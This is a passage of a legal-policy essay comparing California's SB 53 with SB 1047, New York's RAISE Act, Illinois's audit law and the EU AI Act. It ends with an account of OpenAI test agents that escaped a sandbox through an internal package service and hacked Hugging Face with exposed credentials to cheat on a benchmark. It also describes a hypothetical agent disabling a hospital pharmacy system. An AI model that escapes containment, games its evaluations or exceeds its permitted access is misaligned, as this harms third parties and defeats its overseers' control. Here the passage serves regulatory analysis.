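Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little. He summarized the law as requiring a company to adopt a safety plan of its choice, communicate honestly about it and not violate it.

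The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) developed this complaint in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* in November 2025. ARI welcomed the law as a first step but objected that nobody systematically verifies whether companies keep their promises, so enforcement depends on press reports, employee tips and the attorney general's suspicions. It also objected that the law does not require the promises to be any good, that a company can drop one by publishing an updated policy, and that a company that finds a catastrophic risk in a model already on sale has no duty under the Act to reduce it.

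Most of this is accurate. The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute began much as ARI predicted, with an outside group reading public documents. But ARI probably goes too far in arguing that a company could in effect announce that it does "essentially nothing" about these risks because it doesn't think they matter. The Act defines a framework as documented "protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and a statement that the company has no protocols hardly fits that definition. The attorney general could argue that the company had not published a compliant document, but would find it much harder to challenge a company that had a few weak protocols.

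The main defence of SB 53 is that it is meant to produce evidence for later laws. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) presented it this way in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, soon after Newsom signed it. Singer, Ziosi and others make the case at length in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie report published in November 2026. They accept that SB 53 "will not, and should not, be the final chapter", and recommend that California strengthen the field of outside evaluation and ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. They consider some important questions still open, such as how detailed a framework should be.

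The report's contributors know the subject well, but they also have reasons to want SB 53's approach to succeed. One of them, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, also co-led the state-commissioned report on which the law drew, and he has since joined Anthropic. Another now works at the state office that receives incident reports.

The evidence argument is a good defence of the duty to publish. If five companies try five ways of containing a dangerous model and describe them honestly, the legislature will learn more than if it had guessed at one method and imposed it on all five. The argument is weaker on verification. *Trust but Verify* describes an approach that empowers government bodies to check companies' claims, but SB 53 gives no official the power to inspect a model, rerun a test or demand the records behind a summary. The attorney general can issue subpoenas under other laws. But the California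 Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed over OpenAI's July attack on Hugging Face, alleges that the company answered subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages.

The argument also doesn't justify letting a company drop a promise immediately. If the Act delayed any weakening of a framework until 30 days after the company published the change, legislators would still get the same information, and critics would have a month to object before the company could release a model under the weaker rules.

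California has at least begun to reconsider the law quickly, as its defenders hoped. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, which had opposed the law, made this request in August 2026. In November, the state announced next steps toward mandatory standards (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). But OpenAI made its request after an attack that, in the state's view, fell below SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, 2026).

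### Model reports and internal-use summaries

A frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified model. Most of the basic contents are routine facts, such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. The report must also give people a way to contact the developer, which could help if someone outside the company discovers a danger. Large developers must add summaries of their risk assessments and the results, and state how far outside evaluators took part. They could comply with the last requirement by reporting that none did.

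A company must summarise only the assessments it carried out under its own framework, so SB 53 contains no separate duty to test a model. The company may also publish the report at the same time as it releases the model, so nobody outside the company gets a chance to object first. A missing report wouldn't make a model more dangerous, but without it a hospital or bank might make a worse decision about whether to use the model.

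The duty to publish applies only when outsiders can use, modify or build on the model. A company can run its most capable model internally for months without publishing anything about it, even though the internal model may have more computing power and fewer restrictions than the version on sale. For internal use, large developers must instead send California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk every three months, or on another "reasonable schedule" that the company chooses and reports to the office.

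These summaries may be the only regular information the state receives about unreleased models, so it is a pity that the Act doesn't require anyone to respond to them. Nor does it specify how detailed they must be. Cal OES must protect the summaries and limit access to staff with a specific need to know, but the Act gives it no power to halt a test or order a repair. A worrying summary might lead someone at the office to contact the company, but that would help only if the office has staff who can recognise a worrying result and the company listens.

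Some secrecy is reasonable here, because a detailed account of how a model escaped its controls could help someone repeat the escape. But secrecy weakens the claim that the law produces evidence. The legislature's findings call for "standardized, and objective reporting", yet the Act sets no common format and withholds some of the most informative documents from outside researchers.

### When an incident counts

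Developers have 15 days from discovery to report a critical safety incident to Cal OES. SB 53 recognises four kinds.

| Event | What must also be true |
|---|---|
| Someone accesses, changes or steals a model's weights without permission | Death or bodily injury results |
| A catastrophic risk materialises | Harm results |
| The developer loses control of a model | Death or bodily injury results |
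| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | It happens outside a test designed to provoke it, and demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk |

Only the last type of reportable incident covers near misses. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of a frontier model, the developer would have nothing to report under this section until somebody got hurt, and by then the thieves might have had the model for a year. The developer would also have nothing to report if an agent broke into a dozen companies and injured nobody, unless the damage was catastrophic or the agent deceived the developer along the way.

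The medical device rule is much stricter because it also covers dangerous malfunctions that have not hurt anyone. An equivalent AI rule would cover a loss of control that could easily have hurt someone.

When an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has a shorter deadline of 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. This is potentially the most protective reporting duty in the Act, because the police can warn people or shut something down. But the duty applies only to critical safety incidents, and three of the four kinds require that harm has already occurred. So SB 53 might not require a developer to call anyone if it lost control of an agent and expected the agent to kill someone the next day. The developer would surely call anyway, and other laws might require it to, but the gap looks like a drafting mistake.

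SB 53 also requires little detail in incident reports. The state's form must include fields for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether internal use was involved. Device makers must also investigate the cause of each event, whereas SB 53 only requires the framework to describe how the company identifies and responds to incidents.

Cal OES must review the reports developers send. It may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but it doesn't have to. CalMatters (2025) points out that journalists cannot get the reports through public records requests, and that even legislators' copies may have redactions. A rival developer with the same flaw in its own model has no right to see a report either.

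### False statements and whistleblowers

SB 53 forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. Statements that are reasonable and made in good faith are exempt.

This duty requires no safety work, but the value of every other document depends on it. It can also protect people directly. The surgeon in the Fourth Circuit's 1960 case chose the wrong nail because its label had the wrong number. Similarly, a power company might connect a model to its control systems because the developer falsely claimed to have tested the model for sabotage.

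The whistleblower rules do better on the working questions than any other duty except following the framework. A developer may not retaliate against a covered employee who tells the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible colleague about a breach of the Act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give the person who used it monthly updates on the investigation, and normally share disclosures with officers and directors every quarter. An employee who sues must show that the disclosure contributed to the retaliation. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway. Courts can order the company to stop retaliating and to pay a successful employee's legal fees.

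The weak point of the Act's whistleblower protections is who they cover. The Act protects employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. A product manager who overhears that the safety team skipped a test may not be covered, although an engineer on that team is.

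"Illusion" is too strong, because an older California law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, still protects other employees who report violations of SB 53. The product manager would be protected if she reported that the company had broken its framework, but less protected if she reported a danger that broke no law. This gap matters because SB 53 makes so few dangerous things illegal. SB 53 also sends no inspectors into AI companies, so the state depends on employees to learn what happens inside them.

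### A late summary and a skipped safeguard

Under negligence per se, a California court presumes a defendant was careless only if breaking the law caused the injury and the law was meant to prevent that kind of harm. To see which SB 53 duties could meet this test, suppose a large developer called Tern is testing an AI agent internally. On 20 April the agent gets onto the internet and disables a hospital's pharmacy system. A patient receives the wrong dose and suffers kidney damage.

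In the first version, Tern had to send the state its quarterly summary by 31 March but sent it on 12 May, six weeks late. The patient can easily prove the breach but would struggle to prove that it caused the harm to her kidneys. For a summary filed on time to prevent that harm, someone at Cal OES would have had to read it, spot the danger and persuade Tern to stop the test within 20 days, with no power under the Act to order Tern to stop. *Talley* would treat the duty to file the summary as administrative in any case.

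*Talley* does not bind California's courts, and in *Coleman* a California court let a patient argue negligence per se over reports that a device maker never sent to the FDA. But reports to the FDA can reach doctors through a public database. Tern's summary would have stayed in a confidential file, so the hospital would have learned nothing from it. The patient in Tern's case would probably lose even before a judge who agreed with *Coleman*.

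In the second version, Tern sends its summary on time. Tern has promised in its framework that staff will disconnect the test network from the internet before testing a model's hacking skills, but a manager skips this step to save two days. The agent escapes through that connection. The breach is now clear, and so is the causal link, because the agent could not have reached the hospital without the connection.

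Tern's lawyers would have two serious arguments left. One is that the framework duty concerns catastrophes with more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, not one injured patient. She could answer that the Act also treats a loss of control that injures a single person as a critical safety incident, so legislators evidently considered smaller accidents too. She could add that the precaution is the same for both, since unplugging the network would have worked whether one hospital was at risk or fifty. Her answer seems better, though a judge could accept either side's argument.

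Tern's other argument is harder for her. Tern itself decided that test networks should be disconnected, and California's legislature never made that decision for AI companies. In *Iacangelo*, Judge Friedman rejected a claim because Congress had not decided how much care to take, and Tern could say the same of SB 53. In its findings, the legislature even says it intends "to create more transparency", and it mentions separately that safety will depend partly on developers taking due care.

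The patient's best reply is that the legislature did make one judgment about conduct, that a company must do what its framework promises. The Tennessee nursing home case helps her a little, because the court let jurors judge whether staff had followed Martha French's care plan, which the legislature had not written. But the court treated a failure to follow the plan as ordinary negligence and did not give the plan the force of a statute.

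It is therefore uncertain whether a California court would presume carelessness. If it did, Tern could try to rebut the presumption, but that would be hard because it skipped the step to save two days. If it did not, the patient could still bring an ordinary negligence claim and would probably want to show the jury Tern's framework. Tern publicly called the precaution necessary, so it would have trouble arguing that no reasonable company would have taken it.

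The result also depends heavily on how Tern worded its promise. If the framework had promised only "appropriate network controls", jurors would have had to decide what was appropriate, and the patient could not have relied on a definite rule. If Tern had deleted the promise a week before the test and published the change, she could not have alleged a breach, though jurors might have considered the deletion relevant.

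### Who else can sue

SB 53 doesn't directly address lawsuits by people an AI model has injured. Only the attorney general can seek the civil penalty, and the law expressly helps only whistleblowers to sue. A developer could argue that the legislature meant to leave all other enforcement to the state, and could cite the bill's history as support. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that tech industry lobbying weakened the bill and that legislators traded away liability provisions.

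An injured person would rely on section 5 of the Act, under which the Act's duties are cumulative with those under other laws and "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law". Ordinary negligence suits and the presumption in the Evidence Code both existed already, so the Act appears to leave them alone, even though a new right to sue was dropped from the bill. The attorney general's office also takes the view, in the *California AG’s Legal Advisory on the Application of Existing Laws to AI*, that businesses can be liable in tort when their use of AI causes harm, particularly if they use it negligently.

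Another route is California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Courts have long treated a breach of another statute as an unlawful practice under this law. A private plaintiff who has lost money or property can ask for a court order and for the money back, but not for damages, so the law would do little for Tern's victim. It may be more useful to advocacy groups, four of which sued five AI companies under it in November 2026, as set out in the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026).

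### The first year of reports and enforcement

Developers and members of the public can report incidents confidentially through a portal described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. It is unclear how many reports have arrived. Starting on 1 January 2027, Cal OES must send the legislature and the governor an annual report with anonymised, combined information about the incidents it has reviewed. A count of zero would be hard to interpret, because it could mean that no serious incident happened, that the definitions excluded those that did, or that a company didn't report one.

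The state has also obtained incident figures through an investigation, which the attorney general opened in September and followed with a subpoena at the end of that month. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators that it had lost control of AI agents during testing more than 80 times. The state alleges that OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents.

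California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the company broke its own internal policies. That sounds much like a breach of SB 53's framework duty, but the complaint's caption cites the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law. OpenAI's spokesperson responded that the suit singled the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

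The state is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each proven violation of the Unfair Competition Law. At that rate, one defendant would have to commit 400 violations to owe as much as a single maximum penalty under SB 53. But the older laws also let the attorney general ask a judge to order OpenAI to change how it works, while SB 53's penalty section provides only for monetary penalties.

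## Outside standards in SB 1047, New York, Illinois and the European Union

SB 53 lets California sue a developer that breaks its own safety promises, but not one whose promises are weak. Two earlier bills included an outside standard, which would have let someone outside the company find its precautions inadequate. Governor Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in 2024, and New York's legislature removed the standard from the RAISE Act before the act took effect. The European Union's AI Act contains an outside standard, and a regulator has been able to enforce it since August 2026.

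### Reasonable care in SB 1047

SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

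Reasonable care is the ordinary standard in negligence suits, so under SB 1047 a court could have found a developer careless even if its staff had followed the company's safety plan. Suppose Tern, the imaginary developer whose agent disabled a hospital's pharmacy system, had promised only "appropriate network controls" and then tested the agent on a network connected to the internet. Under SB 53, the attorney general would have to show that Tern broke this vague promise, whereas under SB 1047 the attorney general could have argued that no careful developer would run such a test without disconnecting the network from the internet.

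Under SB 1047, courts would have considered four factors, none of them conclusive: the quality of the company's plan, how faithfully the company followed it, how it compared with the plans of developers of similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the company had investigated the risks. The plan also had to be specific enough for an outsider to tell easily whether staff had followed it. A thin or vague plan would have counted against the company, whereas under SB 53 a company can protect itself by promising little.

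Other duties were more definite. Before training a model, a developer would have had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training and every copy of the model under its control. A developer that published its model's weights would not have had to shut down copies that others had downloaded. An inspector could have checked the shutdown duty by timing a drill.

The bill would also have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, or using it themselves except to train it, evaluate it or comply with the law. The ban would therefore have applied to a company that kept a dangerous model private and used it to write software. For internal use, SB 53 requires only that large developers send the state a summary of any risk assessment they make.

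From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked each year whether the developer complied with all of these duties, including reasonable care. The bill let the auditor see unredacted documents and required the developer to publish a redacted audit report. The developer would still have chosen the auditor, as Gujarat's factories chose theirs. The bill also gave the state until January 2027, a year after the audits were to begin, to issue binding rules for auditors.

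The attorney general could have asked a court to stop a breach before it hurt anyone, whereas a person can sue for negligence only after being injured. The attorney general could have sought fines only if a breach caused harm or imminently threatened public safety. The maximum fine for a first violation was 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or $100 million if that computing power cost $1 billion.

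### The arguments over the veto

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 because he thought it was too broad and not properly based on risk, according to a summary by the technology trade association CCIA, *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025). In his veto message, he argued that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the largest ones, and that the bill did not consider whether a model was used in a high-risk setting.

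Training cost is a crude measure of danger, but SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations. If small models can also be dangerous, that is a better reason to cover some of them than to drop the duties on large ones. The objection is stronger against SB 1047 than against SB 53 because SB 1047 required much more of developers, so covering the wrong models would have imposed a larger unnecessary burden.

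People who publish model weights for anyone to use raised a second objection. The duty of care extended to modified copies of a model, unless the modification cost so much that whoever made it became a developer too. If a stranger spent $50,000 removing a published model's safeguards, a court could have asked whether the original developer had taken reasonable care to prevent this. Nobody yet knows how to make safeguards that reliably survive such changes, so a cautious company might have stopped publishing its most capable models. Supporters could answer that a model whose safeguards can be removed for $50,000 is dangerous no matter who removes them. Both points are right, and which matters more depends on how much harm the model could do.

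The lack of evidence was probably the best reason for the veto. In 2024 few people could say with confidence what a careful developer should do, and a judge would have known less than the developers. To address this, the bill would have required a state agency to issue guidance every year, with the approval of a new nine-member board, but the first guidance was not due until January 2027. After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice. Their report, by Bommasani and colleagues, took no position on any particular bill and based its principles on "trust but verify".

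Supporters thought waiting was the greater risk. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis of an earlier draft of the bill, opens with a letter in which current and former employees of frontier AI companies warned that losing control of autonomous AI systems could end in human extinction. The state Senate had passed the bill by 32 votes to 1.

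Supporters could also point to the companies' own promises. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, OpenAI, Google, Meta and others promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below certain thresholds. SB 1047 would have turned a similar promise into law, but let a court overrule the company on how much risk was too much.

### New York's ban on unreasonable risk

Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that the state bills of 2025 left out some of the most disputed parts of SB 1047, such as developer liability. But New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, kept a ban on releasing dangerous models.

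Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* sets out the main provisions of that version. A large developer could not deploy a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Deployment included internal use, as in SB 1047. The developer also had to implement appropriate safeguards and keep records of its tests. The maximum penalties were $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50.

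Gluck classifies the ban as strict liability, meaning legal responsibility that does not depend on carelessness. The label is partly right because the ban was about how dangerous the model was. A developer that tested carefully and still missed a danger might have broken the law. But a court would have had to decide which risks were unreasonable, and it would probably have weighed the danger against the burden of reducing it, as courts do in negligence cases.

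The bill also limited developers' responsibility for what other people did with their models. If a terrorist used a model to make a weapon, the harm counted against the developer only if its own conduct was a substantial factor, the terrorist's conduct was a foreseeable and probable result, and the developer could reasonably have prevented it.

Governor Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after legislators agreed to change it. She objected in a memorandum that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). This resembles the vagueness objection that defeats some negligence per se claims. Legislators removed the duty to have appropriate safeguards and largely copied SB 53, although they could have met her objection by specifying which safeguards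 they wanted. Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's summary, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

### Which duties survived

The amendment (New York State Senate, 2026) repeals and replaces the original text. The new version takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| Duty in the June 2025 version | The amended Act |
|---|---|
| Do not deploy a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Removed |
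| Put appropriate safeguards in place | Removed; the framework must describe how the developer applies mitigations |
| Write and implement a plan with reasonable protections | Write, implement and comply with a framework, with no requirement that its protections be reasonable |
| Keep records of tests and their results | Replaced by published summaries of risk assessments |
| Review the plan every year | Kept |
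| Report safety incidents within 72 hours | Kept, but for far fewer kinds of incident |

The only substantive duty left is for a company to follow its own framework, as in SB 53. New York's wording is slightly stronger, because the framework must describe "in detail" how the company "handles" each topic, while SB 53 requires a description of how the company "approaches" it. In an updated comparison, Gluck suggests that "handles" may imply slightly more about putting the framework into practice. "In detail" could matter more, because the attorney general could cite it to reject a framework that covers a topic in two lines. But a company could still comply by describing a weak precaution in detail.

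The 72-hour deadline is shorter than SB 53's 15 days. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has happened, or earlier if it learns enough to reasonably believe one has. The developer therefore can't delay its report by prolonging its investigation.

However, the amended Act also adopts SB 53's narrow definition of a critical safety incident. The June 2025 version covered the theft of model weights, a critical failure of safety controls, and a model acting on its own without a user's request, if the event provided demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. A developer would have had to report a theft that met this test within 72 hours, even if the thieves had not yet used the weights. The new version, like SB 53, requires no report until the theft leads to an injury or death. The old definition with a 15-day deadline would probably have protected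 people better than the new definition with a 72-hour one.

The amended Act adds a registration duty that SB 53 lacks. No large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a statement with the state and paid its share of the cost of running the scheme. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, major owners and contacts. New York therefore still bans some releases, but the ban depends on filing and payment, not on how dangerous the model is. The fine for failing to file is $1,000 a day. Under *Talley*, this would surely count as an administrative requirement.

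The fee may do more for safety than the form because it pays for a new office within the Department of Financial Services, New York's regulator of banks and insurers. That office will receive the incident reports. Staff shortages weakened California's workplace inspections, and a regulator with its own income is better able to avoid them.

New York omits one of SB 53's more protective duties. Gluck notes that the RAISE Act does not address whistleblowers.

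### New York's rulemaking power and private suits

The new office can make rules to implement the Act. It can also consider requiring more information from developers, including what they learn after an incident and copies of their frameworks. New York could therefore fill some gaps without new legislation. SB 53 gives no California agency a comparable power to add duties.

The office probably could not set minimum precautions, because the Act's examples of further requirements all concern reporting or publication. It might be able to define what counts as describing a mitigation "in detail", and a demanding definition would make it harder to hide a weak precaution. But a rule that every developer must disconnect its test network would require more than a description, and a developer would have a good case for challenging it. The office has more control than California over summaries of risks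 from internal use. A developer that doesn't want to report every three months needs the office to agree to another schedule, while in California it only has to inform the state.

The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, a tenth of the original maximums. The Act states that it does not create a private right of action (a right for individuals to sue under the Act). The June 2025 version had no such right either.

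As under SB 53, people injured by an AI model can still sue for ordinary negligence, but it is less clear whether they can use a violation of the Act to prove carelessness. A developer would argue that this amounts to a private suit over the violation. The injured person would answer that negligence per se creates no new right, because it is an existing way to prove carelessness in an existing kind of suit. The injured person's argument seems better, but SB 53 has no equivalent clause, so the same claim would be easier to make in California.

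### Illinois and its auditors

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act follows the same model as the California and New York laws. It requires critical safety incidents to be reported within 72 hours, as in New York, or within 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent. Reports go to both the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency, according to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine says the law also strengthens internal reporting for whistleblowers and stops local governments from passing their own AI rules.

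The main innovation is that, from January 2028, a large developer must hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance with the section on safety frameworks. The auditor must report whether the developer complied and make recommendations, according to DLA Piper (2026). The auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer, according to the software reseller Carahsoft.

This partly answers the complaint that nobody systematically checks whether developers keep their promises under SB 53. If Tern promised to disconnect its test network and a manager skipped the step, an auditor who interviewed staff and read the test logs could find out. But if Tern had promised nothing about the network, the auditor would have no breach to report. SB 1047's auditors would have examined whether the company took reasonable care, so they could have faulted it for leaving the network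 connected. An Illinois auditor might still recommend disconnecting it, and ignoring that advice would look bad for the company in a later negligence suit.

Akerman, a law firm, compares the Illinois law to federal securities laws. Companies must disclose their risks, and the public judges those risks. The law does not give Illinois the power to declare a model good or bad.

Disclosure helps people who can use it to avoid a risk. An investor who reads about a company's risks can decline to buy its shares, and a bank can decline to use a model with a weak safety framework. But a hospital attacked by someone else's AI agent never chose the model, and reading the developer's framework would not have protected it. Most of the catastrophes these laws cover would hurt people who, like the hospital, did not choose the model.

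Only the Illinois attorney general can enforce the state's law, and the maximum penalties are the same as in New York, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The law creates no private right of action, according to Carahsoft's summary.

*Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* (Zimmermann, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the Illinois bill before the legislature passed it in May. Companies can have good reasons to support a law, including a wish to bind less careful rivals, but their support also suggests that they expected to comply without changing much. CSIS found the same pattern across the states, where the strictest bills failed and the ones that became law mirrored existing industry practice.

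In its comparison of the three state laws, AEI credits mandated transparency with holding developers to their safety commitments. This is a fair description of the framework duty, but it is a better argument for making companies keep their commitments than for letting them decide what to commit to.

### Article 55 and the duty to mitigate

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

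Article 55 requires the developer of such a model to evaluate it, including through adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The developer must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, track serious incidents and report them without undue delay, and adequately protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

The largest difference between Article 55 and SB 53 is the duty to mitigate. A company that accurately described a serious risk and then did nothing about it would break Article 55, even if its own framework allowed this. The article does not specify how much mitigation is enough, and "adequate" protection is no more precise than SB 1047's "reasonable care".

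The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, supplies much of the missing detail. Signing is voluntary, and a company that follows the code can use it to demonstrate compliance. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. A company that does not sign is still bound by Article 55 and has to show some other way of complying.

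Under the safety and security chapter, a developer must decide before release whether a model's risks are acceptable. It first identifies the risks, which always include weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. For each risk, it defines measurable levels of danger and states which it would accept. It then tests the model and compares the results with those levels, leaving a margin for error. If a risk is unacceptable, the developer may not go ahead until it has reduced it.

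For example, a company might decide not to release a model that helps novices complete more than 30% of the steps needed to make a dangerous virus. Its tests put the model at 27%, but they could easily be wrong by five points. To keep a proper safety margin, the company should add safeguards and test again.

The developer still chooses the 30% figure, much as a meat plant sets its own temperature limit. But it must justify the figure in a report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, and the office can disagree. The report is normally due by the time the model goes on sale. The developer doesn't need to wait for approval, unlike an oil company, which must have it before running a platform in British waters.

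The Code also requires a company to have independent evaluators test its model, in addition to its own staff. The company picks the evaluators. It is exempt if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it looks for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. The second exemption is understandable while evaluators are scarce, but it could excuse a company that didn't look very hard.

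The security measures must protect a model's weights against both insiders and outside attackers, such as criminal groups. This standard is easier to check than most because a company can test its security by hiring people to try to steal the weights.

The Code sets separate deadlines for the first report of a serious incident, depending on the harm.

| What the model led to | Deadline for the first report |
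|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

New York's 72-hour deadline is shorter than most of these. But if a gang stole a model's weights and had not yet used them, Europe would require a report within five days and New York would not require one. Europe's deadline is shorter for a theft than for a death, possibly because stolen weights can do more damage each day the thieves have them.

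### What the AI Office can do

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission, acting through the AI Office, has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents. It can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to help, with access to the model and, if necessary, its source code. If an evaluation raises serious and well-founded concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce it. It can also restrict a model's availability or have it withdrawn from the European market.

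The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe €600 million, so paying the fine would rarely be cheaper than installing a safeguard, whereas under SB 53 it might be.

These powers do well on the second and third working questions, because an outsider can find a precaution inadequate and then do something about it. Four months is too short to judge whether they make models safer. Food inspectors had similar powers over hazard plans and still had to be able to recognize a bad one. The AI Office will likewise need staff who can tell a hard test from an easy one, and AI companies can pay such people far more than a public body can.

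GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* argues that the three state laws together move American regulation towards something comparable to the AI Act. The comparison is reasonable for documents, since developers on both sides of the Atlantic now write frameworks, summarise their risk assessments and report incidents. It is much less accurate for enforcement, because no official in California, New York or Illinois can use these laws to order a developer to add a precaution that its framework does not promise.

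### The case for and against an outside standard

The main argument for an outside standard is that a company has reasons to accept more risk than the public would. The company keeps most of the profit from a successful release, while other people bear most of the losses from a catastrophe. A rule that lets the company choose its own precautions does not solve this problem. Publicity may help, but mainly when customers care about the risk and can understand the framework.

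An outside standard can also protect careful developers from less careful competitors. Suppose one company spends three months strengthening its safeguards while a rival releases a similar model without them. SB 53 allows the rival to do this and take the first company's customers, provided it never promised the safeguards. If a regulator could require both companies to have them, the careful one would lose fewer customers by waiting.

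Critics answer that such standards are either vague or soon out of date, and that a legislature that fixes one fault tends to make the other worse. A duty to "take reasonable care" will still make sense in ten years, but a developer can't be sure in advance how a court will interpret it. "Score below 20% on this test" is clear, but the test may be worthless within a year, because models improve quickly and may learn to recognise it.

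SB 1047's comparison with other developers was a partial solution. A standard based on what similar companies do rises as they improve, without anyone amending the law, but a whole industry can be careless. In *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 case, two barges sank in a storm that their tugs could have avoided if they had carried working radios to receive weather reports. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court still held the owner responsible because a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. SB 1047 left courts free to reason this way, since the comparison was only one of four factors.

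Another objection is that officials may be too cautious. They will be blamed if they allow a model that causes a disaster, but they will rarely hear from the people a delayed model would have helped. Delay does harm if, for instance, the model would have found security flaws before criminals did. This is a stronger argument against requiring approval for every release than against the European arrangement, in which a developer can release a model without permission and the regulator has to justify stepping in.

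Some precautions would also become obsolete faster than others. A required score on a particular test would need constant revision. But in five years, developers will probably still need to be able to shut down their models, protect the weights from theft, and disconnect a network before testing a model's hacking skills. Legislators could require a few precautions like these by name and leave harder judgments, such as how much risk is acceptable, to a broader standard with regular guidance from an expert agency. SB 1047 had roughly this structure, and California announced steps toward mandatory standards of its own in November 2026.

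## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. California's SB 53 had been in force for six months, but none of its duties stopped the attack. A state official later testified that OpenAI did not have to report it.

Much of what the public knows about the attack comes from OpenAI, which published a technical report on 26 August, the same day two outside research groups published theirs (Forlini, 2026). In its report, OpenAI admits much that is embarrassing. The complaint California filed in November goes further, but the state still has to prove its allegations of carelessness and deception.

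### How a hacking test became an attack

OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could hack. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which it sells, and the other was a research model that only a few of its staff used. It had switched off the safeguards that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks, because they would have hidden what the models could do. The models worked in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep them off the internet, but they could reach an internal service that supplied software packages. They found flaws in that service and got online through it.

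The agents were trying to cheat on a test of 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has ever solved in OpenAI's own runs. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had improvised to share what they found. The agents guessed that Hugging Face might store the answers, and they began breaking in with login credentials that its users had left exposed on the internet.

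About 1,200 agents found the message board and 700 joined the attack, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. OpenAI says the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and cut off the agents' access on 13 July. The state says the attack lasted roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face wrote in a statement on 16 July that the attack matched a scenario "the industry has been forecasting", according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. It later counted about 17,600 actions, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*.

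### The warnings OpenAI had

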